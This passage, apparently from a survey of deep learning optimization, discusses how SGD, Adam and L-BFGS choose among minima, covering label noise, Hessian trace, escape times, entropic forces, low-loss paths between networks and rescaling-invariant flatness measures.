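bⱼ² = s/σⱼ and aⱼ² = σⱼ/s, with s² = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2

With equal noise, all of these equal 1, so the trace is 8, the smallest possible value. The table shows the case where the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first target and 0.1 in the second.

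| Minimum | Trace from noisy output | Trace from accurate output | Total trace | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.04 |
| Least fluctuation | 2.97 | 15.76 | 18.73 | 3.13 |

The noisy target disturbs every weight that leads into the first output, including the one from the second hidden unit. The disturbance to that weight is smaller if the second hidden unit is less active, so a₂² falls to 0.14. b₂² must then rise to 7.1 to keep the unit's output correct, which makes the accurate output very sensitive. This adds little to the fluctuation because the noise variance in that output's target is only 0.01.

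When the largest noise standard deviation is 3 times the smallest, the trace is 9.5, and when it is 100 times the smallest, the trace is 146. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any depth, the trace grows at least in proportion to this ratio and at most in proportion to its square. The flattest minimum has the least fluctuation only if the noise is equal in all outputs.

This is a problem for the selection claim. Changing the noise ratio moves the predicted end point without changing the minima or their Hessians, even when the step size and batch size are fixed. Curvature, step size and batch size are therefore not enough to determine which minimum SGD selects in this model. The model has no bearing on the generalization claim, because all its minima give the same predictions.

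The model also shows why a rise or fall in sharpness during training is poor evidence that SGD favors sharp or flat minima. For the network with two inputs and two outputs, a standard random start has an expected trace of 8, whatever the targets are. Noise in the ratio 10 to 1 would raise the trace to 18.7. With equal noise and a teacher that halves its inputs, the trace would fall to 4, the least possible for that teacher. In simulations, runs that started with very different sharpness ended with the same sharpness.

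### Tests with SGD

The theorem concerns the minima of the modified loss, so experiments are needed to test whether SGD reaches them. Xu and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network with noise of standard deviation 10 in both targets, and its trace settled at the predicted minimum. When they reduced the standard deviation for one target to 0.1, the trace rose well above that minimum.

They found the same pattern in small nonlinear networks, including a multilayer network with ReLU units, a recurrent network and a transformer with one attention layer, each trained to imitate a larger network of the same kind. A two-layer network trained on MNIST digits also reached a sharper solution when five of the ten classes had noisier labels than the rest. The trace grew as the noise became more unequal, across architectures and with both squared error and cross-entropy. It leveled off at extreme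 ratios, which they attribute to not training for long enough.

In one linear-network run, the trace stopped rising after a switch from small batches to full-batch gradient descent. This fits the theory, since the full-batch gradient is zero at every minimum and so doesn't move the weights from one to another. The result also distinguishes this rise from progressive sharpening, which happens in full-batch training without any noise.

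These tests show that unequal label noise can make SGD sharpen a network, but the noise was extreme. In the linear network, its standard deviation was up to ten times that of the signal. The networks trained to imitate larger ones had only 4 hidden units, while the larger ones had 100, so some of the smaller networks' remaining error probably came from a poor fit rather than noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect could explain sharpening in language models, where the next word is sometimes nearly certain and sometimes hard to predict, but they did not test this.

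Xu and colleagues state that the theory keeps only the leading effect of the step size, so it applies to small steps and does not explain the edge of stability. The example shows how the theory and the edge of stability could conflict. The flattest minimum has sharpness 2, while the one with the least fluctuation has sharpness 8.5. At η = 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so even full-batch gradient descent could not settle at the minimum the theory predicts. They think very large steps may suppress the sharpening, but leave the question open.

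### Losses built to mislead SGD

The earlier paper *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs cases in which SGD converges to an undesirable point because the noise is low there. Its first example is a loss of one parameter, ½xw², where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability at each step. The average loss is −w²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum. At η = 1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1.5 at every step and moves away from the maximum. SGD multiplies w by 0 or by 3, so after t steps the chance that w is still nonzero is 2⁻ᵗ.

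The effect also occurs when no step lands exactly on zero. At η = 0.8 the two factors are 0.2 and 2.6. Their product is 0.52, which is below 1, so w shrinks in the long run. In simulations at this step size, Ziyin and colleagues added a w⁴ term that creates two minima, at about ±0.71. None of the runs ended in either minimum, although many had started near one of them.

Their example of a preference for sharp minima has two parameters. For one choice of its constants, the average loss is

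w₁⁴ + 6w₁²w₂² + w₂⁴ − w₁² − 2w₂²

The loss has two flat minima at (±0.71, 0), where the Hessian trace is 6, and two sharp minima at (0, ±1), where it is 18. At each step the loss also contains a random term proportional to w₁², which is positive or negative with equal probability. The resulting gradient noise is proportional to w₁, so it is zero at the sharp minima but not at the flat ones. Ziyin and colleagues proved that if this noise is strong enough and SGD converges at all, it converges to a sharp minimum. All 2,000 simulated runs converged to a sharp minimum, including those that started near a flat one.

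The sharp minima in this example also have a lower loss than the flat ones (−1 versus −0.25), so the comparison is not between equally good solutions. But gradient descent with small steps and no noise would stay at a flat minimum if it started there, so the noise moved those runs.

The construction closest to a real network has a single hidden neuron, with output w₂(w₁x)², and is trained on one input with two conflicting targets. At η = 0.001, SGD found the best fit. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle point w₁ = w₂ = 0. The gradient there is zero for both targets, so there is no gradient noise.

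Deep networks share this feature, since the gradient of every example vanishes when all the weights are zero. Large networks also often have some negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training, as they would near a saddle point, although unfinished training could produce the same eigenvalues. Ziyin and colleagues, who note this pattern, describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice. The constructions prove that SGD has no general preference for flat minima, but they do not show how often training a real network goes wrong in this way.

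### Agreement among examples

In the hill example, the individual losses have completely different curvatures, and averaging hides this. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) studies how such differences affect stability at a minimum. Let Hᵢ be the Hessian of the loss on example i. The paper forms a matrix with entries √tr(HᵢHⱼ), which are large when the losses on examples i and j curve sharply in the same directions. The coherence κ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix divided by the largest eigenvalue of any single Hᵢ. If each of n losses curves in only one direction, and all curve equally sharply, κ is 1 when the directions are orthogonal and n when they are the same.

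SGD with batch size B is unstable at a minimum with sharpness λ if

η ≥ (κ/λ) / √(n/B − 1)

The linear model with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the previous section has κ = 1 and λ = ½, so this gives the limit of 2 found there for single-example batches. If both inputs were (0.71, 0), the sharpness would still be ½, but κ would be 2 and the limit would be 4. So among equally sharp minima, those where the examples agree are stable at larger step sizes.

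Chang and Khanna use this to argue that SGD favors simple solutions. They consider a two-layer ReLU network whose target is the product of its first two inputs, each 1 or −1. A solution that memorizes the data, with a separate neuron for each example, has no agreement between examples. They also construct solutions that use the first C inputs, with one neuron for each combination of values. All of these solutions fit the data and have the same Hessian trace, but each unnecessary input a solution uses roughly halves its coherence.

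The coherence alone does not show that the simpler solutions are more stable, because every unnecessary input also roughly halves the sharpness λ, so the ratio κ/λ, which sets the limit, hardly changes. The same happens in the linear model. If both inputs are (1, 0) instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the trace stays at 1 while κ and λ both double, and the limit for single-example SGD is 2 either way.

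In the experiments, runs that started near a simpler solution converged to it faster, but higher curvature in the shared directions could also explain this without any difference in stability. Chang and Khanna also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which evaluates each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. With its strongest setting, the number of components needed to describe the features fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.6, and the coherence measure fell from 134 to 66, although the theory links simple features to high coherence. Their analysis assumes a quadratic loss near the minimum, and they tested it only on small networks. Their work gives good reason to think that agreement among examples affects which minima are stable, but weaker reason to think this explains a preference for simple functions.

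### Adam lowers a different quantity

The optimizer also affects which minimum training reaches. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. In training with label noise, the average squared gradient of parameter i near a minimum is proportional to Hᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian, so that parameter's step size is proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ.

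Under SGD with label noise, the swings have equal variance in every direction and so push the trace down. Under Adam, the swings of parameter i have a variance proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ, so the push to lower each Hᵢᵢ carries that weight. The derivative of √Hᵢᵢ is the derivative of Hᵢᵢ divided by 2√Hᵢᵢ, so the weighted push lowers

Σ √Hᵢᵢ

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved a version of this in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*. In the running example, Adam's measure is |u| + |v|, which, like the trace, is lowest at (1, 1). The diagonal network with input (1, 2) and target 5 does show a difference. The table gives the lowest value of each measure at three solutions.

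| Solution (w₁, w₂) | Hessian trace | Adam's measure |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 20 | 4.47 |
| (1, 2) | 36 | 7.66 |
| (0, 2.5) | 40 | 6.32 |

From (1, 2), SGD with label noise moves toward (5, 0), since the trace falls all the way there. Adam's measure rises at first in that direction but falls toward (0, 2.5), so Adam should move there once its running averages have settled. Both measures are lowest at (5, 0), but Adam's has a peak between the two sparse solutions, so the starting point determines which one Adam reaches.

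Li, Wen and Lyu compared Adam and SGD on sparse regression with 10,000 weights, of which 50 were nonzero in the true rule. With label noise, Adam's test loss dropped sharply toward zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. Adam did worse than SGD in matrix factorization. It reached a lower value of its own sharpness measure but had a higher Hessian trace and a higher test error, probably because its measure does not favor low rank. Whether lowering one kind of sharpness helps can therefore depend on the task.

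The theory assumes that training stays close to a smooth set of minima and that Adam's running averages change very slowly, and it leaves out weight decay. For classification, where the weights grow forever, *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that no single quantity describes Adam's preference in all runs when the network has more than two layers and the learning rate is constant. The preference depends on the path of training and on the learning rate schedule.

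Adam and gradient descent can also learn different features of the data. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, considered points in the plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network aligns every neuron with the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Adam without momentum or averaging changes every weight by the same amount, so the neurons also use the vertical coordinate, even though its gradient is weaker, and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss.

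Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with a small colored patch in one corner that indicated the class, then swapped the colors at test time. Adam reached 86% accuracy and SGD 66.6%. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network on 84%. In a similar test, each image was a digit above a photograph. The digit matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the photograph matched it in all of them. On the worst group of test images, Adam reached 14.2% accuracy and SGD 0.8%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD, so both networks had learned much more about the photographs than their original predictions showed.

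These experiments measured features and accuracy but not curvature, so they do not show that either measure of sharpness caused the difference. They also favor Adam by design, because the easy feature was misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

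## How does SGD end up in one valley rather than another?

Label noise moves the parameters slowly along one connected set of minima. Separate training runs end far apart, and the loss is often high on the straight line between two end points. Researchers call the low-loss region around such an end point a valley. The oldest explanation of how SGD ends up in a particular valley comes from the physics of heat.

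### SGD as a warm particle

A small particle in a warm liquid drifts downhill while random collisions knock it about. In SGD the gradient supplies the slope and the gradient noise supplies the collisions. Suppose the batch gradient has the same variance σ²/B in every parameter, wherever the parameters are. If each step counts as a time η, the random part of the motion has variance ησ²/B per unit of time. For a particle this variance is 2T, where T is the temperature, so

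T = ησ²/(2B)

Doubling the step size therefore heats SGD as much as halving the batch does. After a long enough run, the chance of finding the parameters at θ settles at a fixed value proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. Adding this up over a valley with lowest loss L₀ gives the share of time that SGD spends there, which is proportional to

exp(−L₀/T) / √(product of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

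Suppose two valleys each have one steep direction, with curvature 1 in the first valley and 4 in the second. If they are equally deep, SGD spends twice as long in the flatter one. If the sharper one is deeper by 0.01, which valley SGD favors depends on the temperature T. At T = 0.1, SGD still spends 1.8 times as long in the flatter valley, but at T = 0.001 it spends about 11,000 times as long in the sharper one.

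In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the thermal picture for small step sizes η. In the long run, SGD visits each group of connected minima or saddle points with a frequency of about exp(−E/η), up to normalization, where the energy E depends on the loss and the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, E is 2/σ² times the loss at that group. Curvature does not affect the frequency at this order, so flat valleys are favored only among minima of nearly equal loss.

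### Escape, and how long it takes

A particle at temperature T takes an average time that grows like exp(ΔL/T) to leave a valley over a barrier of height ΔL. Curvature changes only the factor multiplying this exponential. SGD escapes slowly in this way when the step size η is small. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) puts the number of steps needed at about exp(C/η) for some constant C. If a run needs 1,000 steps to escape, halving η raises the number to about a million.

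SGD takes even longer to arrive if it falls into the wrong valley on the way. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, studied a two-parameter loss with three valleys. They started SGD in the middle valley and ran it until it reached the deepest, repeating this 500 times at each step size. Some runs went straight there, while others first crossed into the third valley and had to climb back out. The average time depended on the larger barrier on the detour.

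Curvature matters much more if the noise is stronger in steep directions, as it usually is in neural networks. Suppose a valley with curvature h has temperature τh, where τ is proportional to η/B. The time to escape then grows like exp(ΔL/(τh)). If ΔL/τ = 10, this exponential factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 at curvature 1 and e⁵ ≈ 150 at curvature 2. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) likewise concludes that the structure of SGD noise speeds up escape exponentially.

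### Where the thermal picture breaks down

The formula exp(−L/T) requires noise that is the same everywhere. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru, 2021) relaxes this requirement and finds that SGD trades depth against curvature in an effective loss, which depends on the noise and generally differs from the training loss. The paper's formula needs an extra condition on the noise and an invertible noise covariance. When a network has more parameters than examples, the covariance is not invertible, so the paper adds artificial noise and a penalty on large weights.

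A more basic problem is that the noise can disappear. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured a temperature instead of assuming one. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many fixed step sizes, keeping the batch size at 128 and the length of the weight vector at 1. For each step size, they recorded the average training loss and estimated the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the weights spread. They calculated the temperature by dividing the change in loss between successive step sizes by the change in entropy.

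In a network with 8 channels, too small to fit all the images, the measured temperature rose smoothly with the step size η. A network with 64 channels behaved the same way at step sizes from about 0.001 to 0.01. At smaller steps, its loss and entropy kept falling, and its temperature decayed toward zero. The temperature falls because the gradient noise fades as SGD approaches the minimum. The entropy estimate is rough, as it is for any distribution over so many weights, and the experiments did not vary the batch size B. Even so, they show that η/B does not determine the temperature of a network that can fit its data.

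Theorems about the long run usually exclude this case. In both of their papers, Azizian and colleagues assume that the noise never vanishes in any direction. In the earlier one, they also consider noise proportional to the loss, where a barrier's height depends on the logarithm of the loss. As the loss at the bottom of a valley goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the barrier's height grows without bound.

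The noise may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, with occasional very large jumps. One such jump can carry the parameters out of a valley, so the valley's width matters more than the height of its walls. In the model of *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019), the average time to leave grows as a power of the width. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), it grows only as a power of 1/η, rather than exponentially in 1/η as in the thermal picture. Heavy tails thus make escape plausible within a real training run, and they still favor wide valleys.

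With Gaussian noise, a real training run is usually too short for SGD to reach its stationary distribution. The time SGD takes to escape a valley grows exponentially with 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and practitioners lower η during training, which makes escape even slower. Where SGD ends up therefore depends on its starting point and path as well as on the stationary distribution.

### A push along a flat floor

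Noise can favor flat regions even where there is no barrier to cross. Take the loss

L(x,y) = ½g(y)x²

where g(y) is positive. The floor of this valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The curvature across the valley is g(y), so it changes along the floor. The gradient in y is ½g′(y)x², which is zero on the floor, so without noise the parameters stay where they land.

With noise at temperature T, x swings from side to side. If x moves much faster than y, it has time to settle into the Boltzmann distribution for the current y. This is a Gaussian with variance T/g(y). Replacing x² by this average gives the push on y:

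−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −½T g′(y)/g(y)

The push points toward lower curvature and vanishes when T = 0. Physicists call it an entropic force because it arises from there being more room for random motion in the flat part of the valley.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses the same example but omits the factor ½. Integrating the Boltzmann distribution over x confirms the factor, because it gives each y a probability proportional to 1/√g(y), whereas omitting the factor gives 1/g(y). The direction of the push is the same in both versions.

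The push lowers the logarithm of the curvature, as the theory of Li, Wang and Arora predicts for noise that is equal in all directions. Label noise lowers the curvature itself.

In the running example ½(uv − 1)², the curvature is about u² when u is large, so equal noise gives a push of about −T/u toward (1, 1). But this push is too weak to hold the parameters there. The Boltzmann distribution gives equal weight to the stretches of the curve from u = 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on. These weights add up to infinity, so there is no stationary distribution, and runs wander along the curve.

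In a large network, many directions can steepen together, which makes the effect much stronger. Suppose g is 1 at two points on a valley floor and 4 halfway between them. With one steep direction, the halfway point is half as likely as either end, and with 50 directions that all steepen fourfold, it is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The temperature cancels out of this ratio, so less noise slows the motion without making the halfway point any more likely.

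Two minima can have identical Hessians and be connected by a path of zero loss, yet still be separated by a barrier that comes from the curvature along the path. The Hessian at either minimum does not show this barrier. If such barriers affect which minimum SGD reaches, the curvature at the minimum is not enough to explain the choice.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab looked for such barriers in the image classifier Wide ResNet-16-4, trained on CIFAR-10 from several random starts. Earlier researchers had found that curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, although the straight line between them passes through high loss. To find such paths, Di Carlo and colleagues placed a string of points between two trained networks and lowered the loss at each point while spring-like forces kept the string together.

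The loss was often lower along the paths than at the ends. The Hessian trace and the sharpness rose steeply away from the ends, and the whole estimated spectrum shifted upward. Lower loss does not explain all of this rise, because the loss fell only near the ends and then stayed roughly level while curvature kept rising. Unequal training may explain part of the rise, since the end points were trained with SGD for 200 epochs and the points on the path for four short cycles totaling 25 epochs.

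To measure the push, they started networks at points on a path and ran SGD, returning the parameters to the nearest part of the path after every 15 steps. Returning them after every step would have removed the swings that cause the push. The networks moved back to the nearer end, and those that started deeper inside took longer. They moved faster with smaller batches and with larger steps, even when time was counted as η times the number of steps. Near the end of the path, the networks moved back even though the loss rose slightly in that direction, which plain gradient descent would not do.

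The noise in these tests was strong. The step size was 0.02 and the batch size was 16, so η/B was 0.00125. By the end of the original training, η/B had fallen below 0.000001, or roughly 0.000006 if we allow for momentum. The force may therefore have been hundreds of times weaker late in the original training. The tests show that the force exists, but not how far it moves a network in an ordinary run.

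Di Carlo and colleagues also trained copies of a ResNet-20 together for some number of epochs, then gave each copy its own data order. Copies that separated early ended with high loss on the straight line between them. Copies that separated later had low loss on that line, but the curvature still rose in the middle, so the loss barrier disappeared before the curvature barrier did. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly.

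Many low-loss paths connect two networks, and both methods sample only a few, so a flatter path may exist that neither found. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that the curvature profile looked similar under both methods.

### Early hopping, then freezing

If the copies have to share only the early part of training to end up in the same region, that part probably determines which valley SGD ends up in. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when the valley becomes fixed in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with batches of 50 and η = 0.05. At various times they branched off a copy and continued training it with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, the copy descends into the valley it is already in, so its end point identifies the valley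 SGD occupied when the copy was made.

Copies taken early in training ended at sharper solutions with higher test loss than copies taken later. Yang and colleagues measured flatness by the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. They compared end points by which test images each one misclassified, because swapping neurons can change the weights without changing the network's predictions. From a certain point in training onward, which they call the freezing time, all copies made similar mistakes. In most settings, this point came no later than perfect training accuracy.

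They repeated the experiment for step sizes η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. The freezing time multiplied by η rose with η/B, and so did the average flatness of the final solutions. Because test accuracy hardly varied on this easy task, the experiment provides evidence about which minimum SGD selects but little evidence about generalization.

Stronger noise should weaken the preference for flat valleys if nothing else changes. With a temperature of τh in each valley, the odds of the flatter one are roughly

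exp[(ΔL/τ)(1/h_flat − 1/h_sharp)]

For curvatures 1 and 2 and ΔL/τ = 10, the odds favor the flatter valley by about 150 to 1. Doubling the noise reduces them to 12 to 1. Yang and colleagues found instead that stronger noise raised the odds in their network, and a model with two equally deep valleys explains why. As training proceeds in the model, the barrier between the valleys rises and both valleys get flatter, which also weakens the noise. The parameters eventually stop hopping between valleys, and the odds at that moment become final. Stronger noise keeps the parameters hopping until the barrier is higher, and a higher barrier favors the flatter valley more. By their approximation, the final odds grow as the noise strength to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ is the ratio of the two curvatures. For γ = 2, quadrupling the noise doubles the odds.

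On this account, the relevant curvature is that of the competing valleys at the time of freezing. The chosen valley flattens afterward, so a Hessian measured at the end of training doesn't show that earlier curvature. The account also fits Keskar and colleagues' finding that large-batch training reached flat solutions only if it started from a later point on a small-batch run.

The evidence for hopping is less direct than the evidence for an early choice. Two end points could make different mistakes and have a barrier on the straight line between them, yet still belong to one curved valley, like the networks that Di Carlo and colleagues connected. SGD could then have drifted from one to the other without crossing a barrier. The main experiments also use one small network on MNIST, with a supporting test of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

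### SGD against a quasi-Newton method

Training the same networks with a very different method can also show what SGD contributes. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD in batches of 64 with L-BFGS, which uses the full training set. L-BFGS is a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature from recent gradients and takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. A search along the chosen direction set the length of each step.

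They trained four small networks on MNIST images: a fully connected one, a convolutional one, a recurrent one and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They started each method from 75 random settings and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. For each run, they saved the weights at the lowest training loss and at the lowest test loss. They then picked 300 random pairs from each set, searched for a low path between the two solutions, and recorded the highest loss along it.

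For both sets of saved weights, the barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between L-BFGS solutions in every network except the autoencoder. L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD, but its best test loss was similar. The L-BFGS solutions also lay farther from the center of all the solutions, so the two groups formed something like an inner and an outer shell. When Yu and Morozov compared only the weights with the lowest test loss, the shells nearly merged for the fully connected and convolutional networks but stayed apart for the other two.

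Some of the difference in distance arises because, with cross-entropy loss, weights keep growing as a network fits its data more closely, and L-BFGS fitted more closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoder uses squared error and its shells stayed apart.

Yu and Morozov conclude that SGD finds flatter minima, but they infer this from barrier heights and did not measure the Hessian. The two methods they compare also differ in batch size, direction and step length, so the comparison shows that the optimizer affects which region training reaches, but not that noise causes the difference.

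### Do sharp valleys need noise to be out of reach?

Large steps alone keep full-batch gradient descent out of valleys with sharpness above 2/η. Yang and colleagues present their mechanism as distinct, since SGD in their two-valley model favors the flatter valley even when both are stable. In the running example, at the minimum (3, 1/3), instability drives the run out when η is above 0.22, while below 0.22 only noise can move the parameters away.

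Instability also acts much faster than thermal escape. When Wu, Wang and Su switched runs from full-batch gradient descent to SGD, the runs left their minima within about 10 steps. In the thermal picture, random noise at small temperatures takes longer than that to carry a run over a barrier.

A test by Andreyev and Beneventano also counts against the simple thermal picture. Gaussian noise did not keep the sharpness below 2/η in their runs, although a constant temperature should have lowered it. The entropic push toward flatter regions may exist but act too slowly to offset progressive sharpening.

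Instability could explain the L-BFGS comparison as well as gradient noise could. Near a minimum, an exact Newton step multiplies the displacement by the same factor in every direction, whatever the curvature, so the curvature limit of 2/η does not apply. L-BFGS approximates this step, so it can settle in valleys too sharp for SGD at its usual step size, even if the absence of gradient noise plays no part.

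The branching experiment of Yang and colleagues is harder to explain by large steps alone. Full-batch descent settled in the sharper valleys that SGD later left, so if the full-batch copies kept the SGD run's step size, those valleys were stable without noise. SGD may still have left them because its stability limit is tighter. The push-back that Di Carlo and colleagues measured could also come from either the entropic force or the tighter limit, since smaller batches and larger steps both strengthen the force and tighten the limit. Measuring Batch Sharpness along their paths could separate the two causes. A push-back where Batch Sharpness is well below 2/η would be evidence for the entropic force, because SGD is stable there.

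## Does a flat minimum mean a simpler function?

How well a network generalizes depends on the function it computes, and many parameter settings with different curvature can compute the same function, as (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) do in the running example. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks in general have this property.

### Rescaling two layers

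If we multiply all the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network by a positive number α and divide the output weights by α, the network's function stays the same but the Hessian changes. The entries for pairs of hidden weights are divided by α², the entries for pairs of output weights are multiplied by α², and the mixed entries stay the same. In the running example, all four entries of the Hessian are 1 at (1, 1). Setting α = 3 moves the weights to (3, 1/3) and changes the diagonal entries to 1/9 and 9, which raises the sharpness from 2 to 9.11.

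Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum as sharp as we like. In deeper networks, the same construction can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once. The box measure of Keskar and colleagues fails for the same reason, at least when the search for the highest loss covers all the parameters. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region does not help either, because that volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the running example, this region contains a strip of infinite area around the curve uv = 1.

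However, rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat, because the sharpness on the curve uv = 1 never falls below 2. The argument therefore shows that sharp minima can generalize well, but it doesn't rule out that flat minima always do.

Dinh and colleagues also considered changing how the weights are parameterized. Weight normalization, a common technique, writes a weight vector as w = s·v/|v| and trains s and v. Multiplying v by 10 leaves w unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum look arbitrarily flat or sharp in v.

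### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply is to measure curvature in a way that rescaling does not affect. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) multiplies each Hessian entry by the absolute values of the two weights it is differentiated by. At a minimum of the running example, this turns the diagonal entries v² and u² into u²v² = 1 and the off-diagonal entries into |uv| = 1. The largest eigenvalue is then 2 everywhere on the curve, including at (1, 1) and (3, 1/3).

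Several other measures serve the same purpose. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines one for each neuron, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two more, the Fisher-Rao norm and Relative Flatness. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as a single point. In the running example, this leaves only the product z = uv, and the loss ½(z − 1)² has curvature 1 at its single minimum.

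*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) answers the part of the objection that concerns changes of coordinates. The loss ½(w − 1)² has curvature 1. If we write w = 10a and use a as the parameter, the curvature becomes 100. But a step of length 1 in a is a step of length 10 in w, so the metric G, the matrix that determines the squared length of a small step, also goes from 1 to 100. The product G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, is therefore still 1. In general, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum do not depend on the coordinates.

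This does not help with (1, 1) and (3, 1/3), which are two points in the same coordinate system. With the ordinary metric, G is the identity matrix at both, so the sharpness still differs. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries of this kind for future work. Their result also holds for any metric, so it makes a measure consistent but does not show which metric is right for generalization.

Measures that are unchanged by rescaling also can't be used to determine which minima are stable during training. The stability limit can exclude (3, 1/3) while allowing (1, 1), although the rescaled Hessian has the same eigenvalues at both. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) notes that rescaling can make the ordinary sharpness arbitrarily high, but still uses it because it is the most relevant measure for the dynamics of optimization. The claim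 about which minima training selects therefore needs the ordinary Hessian, whether or not that Hessian reveals anything about the function.

The two can be connected by asking how flat the minima that represent a given function can be. Suppose the target in the running example is m instead of 1. The minima then satisfy uv = m, and their sharpness u² + v² is at least 2|m|. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so it can settle at a network that multiplies by m only if |m| is at most 1/η. This condition constrains the function itself, so rescaling u and v without changing their product does not affect it.

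### One input: a limit on how much the function bends

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and squared error. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at points called knots, where the slope changes. If SGD with step size η can settle at a minimum that fits the data exactly, and no knot coincides with a training input, then

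Σ |change of slope at the knot| · g(knot) ≤ 1/η − ½

The sum runs over all the knots, and the weight g depends only on the training inputs. A larger step size η lowers the limit, so the function must bend less.

The proof begins with the Hessian, which at an exact fit is the average outer product of the output gradients. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. The bias added to the output has derivative 1, which contributes 1 to this squared length. For a hidden neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, let p be the fraction of training inputs on which it is active. Let q be the average distance of those inputs from its knot, and s their average value. The derivatives with respect to the neuron's weights and bias then contribute

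a²p²q² + b²p²(1 + s²) ≥ 2|ab| · p²q√(1 + s²)

This step uses the inequality u² + v² ≥ 2|uv| again. Each neuron changes the slope by |ab|, which rescaling does not affect. The factor p²q√(1 + s²) becomes g, which uses the smaller of the values for the two sides of the knot. Summing over the neurons shows that the sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum, and requiring the sharpness to be at most 2/η gives the bound.

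Suppose the training inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A knot at 0 has two inputs on each side, so p = ½, q = 2 and s = ±2, and g is 1.12. A knot at 2 has only the input 3 on its right, so p = ¼, q = 1 and s = 3, and g is 0.20. With η = 0.1, the weighted sum can be at most 9.5, so the slope can change by up to 8.5 at 0 and up to 48 at 2. Outside the range of the inputs, g is zero, so the bound doesn't limit the change in slope.

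Mulayoff and colleagues trained such a network and tripled the step size once gradient descent was near a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at another minimum with a smoother function. In this setting, the stability limit makes functions simpler in the sense that they bend less. Whether that improves predictions depends on whether the true function is smooth. The limit also constrains the function only weakly near the edges of the data.

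### Low-rank matrix recovery

In some models, the flattest solution is also provably the right one. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, studied the recovery of a hidden low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The model's estimate is a product of two factors, X = LRᵀ, which may be much larger than the hidden matrix requires. They measure flatness by the Hessian trace, with each factor's share divided by the number of rows in that factor.

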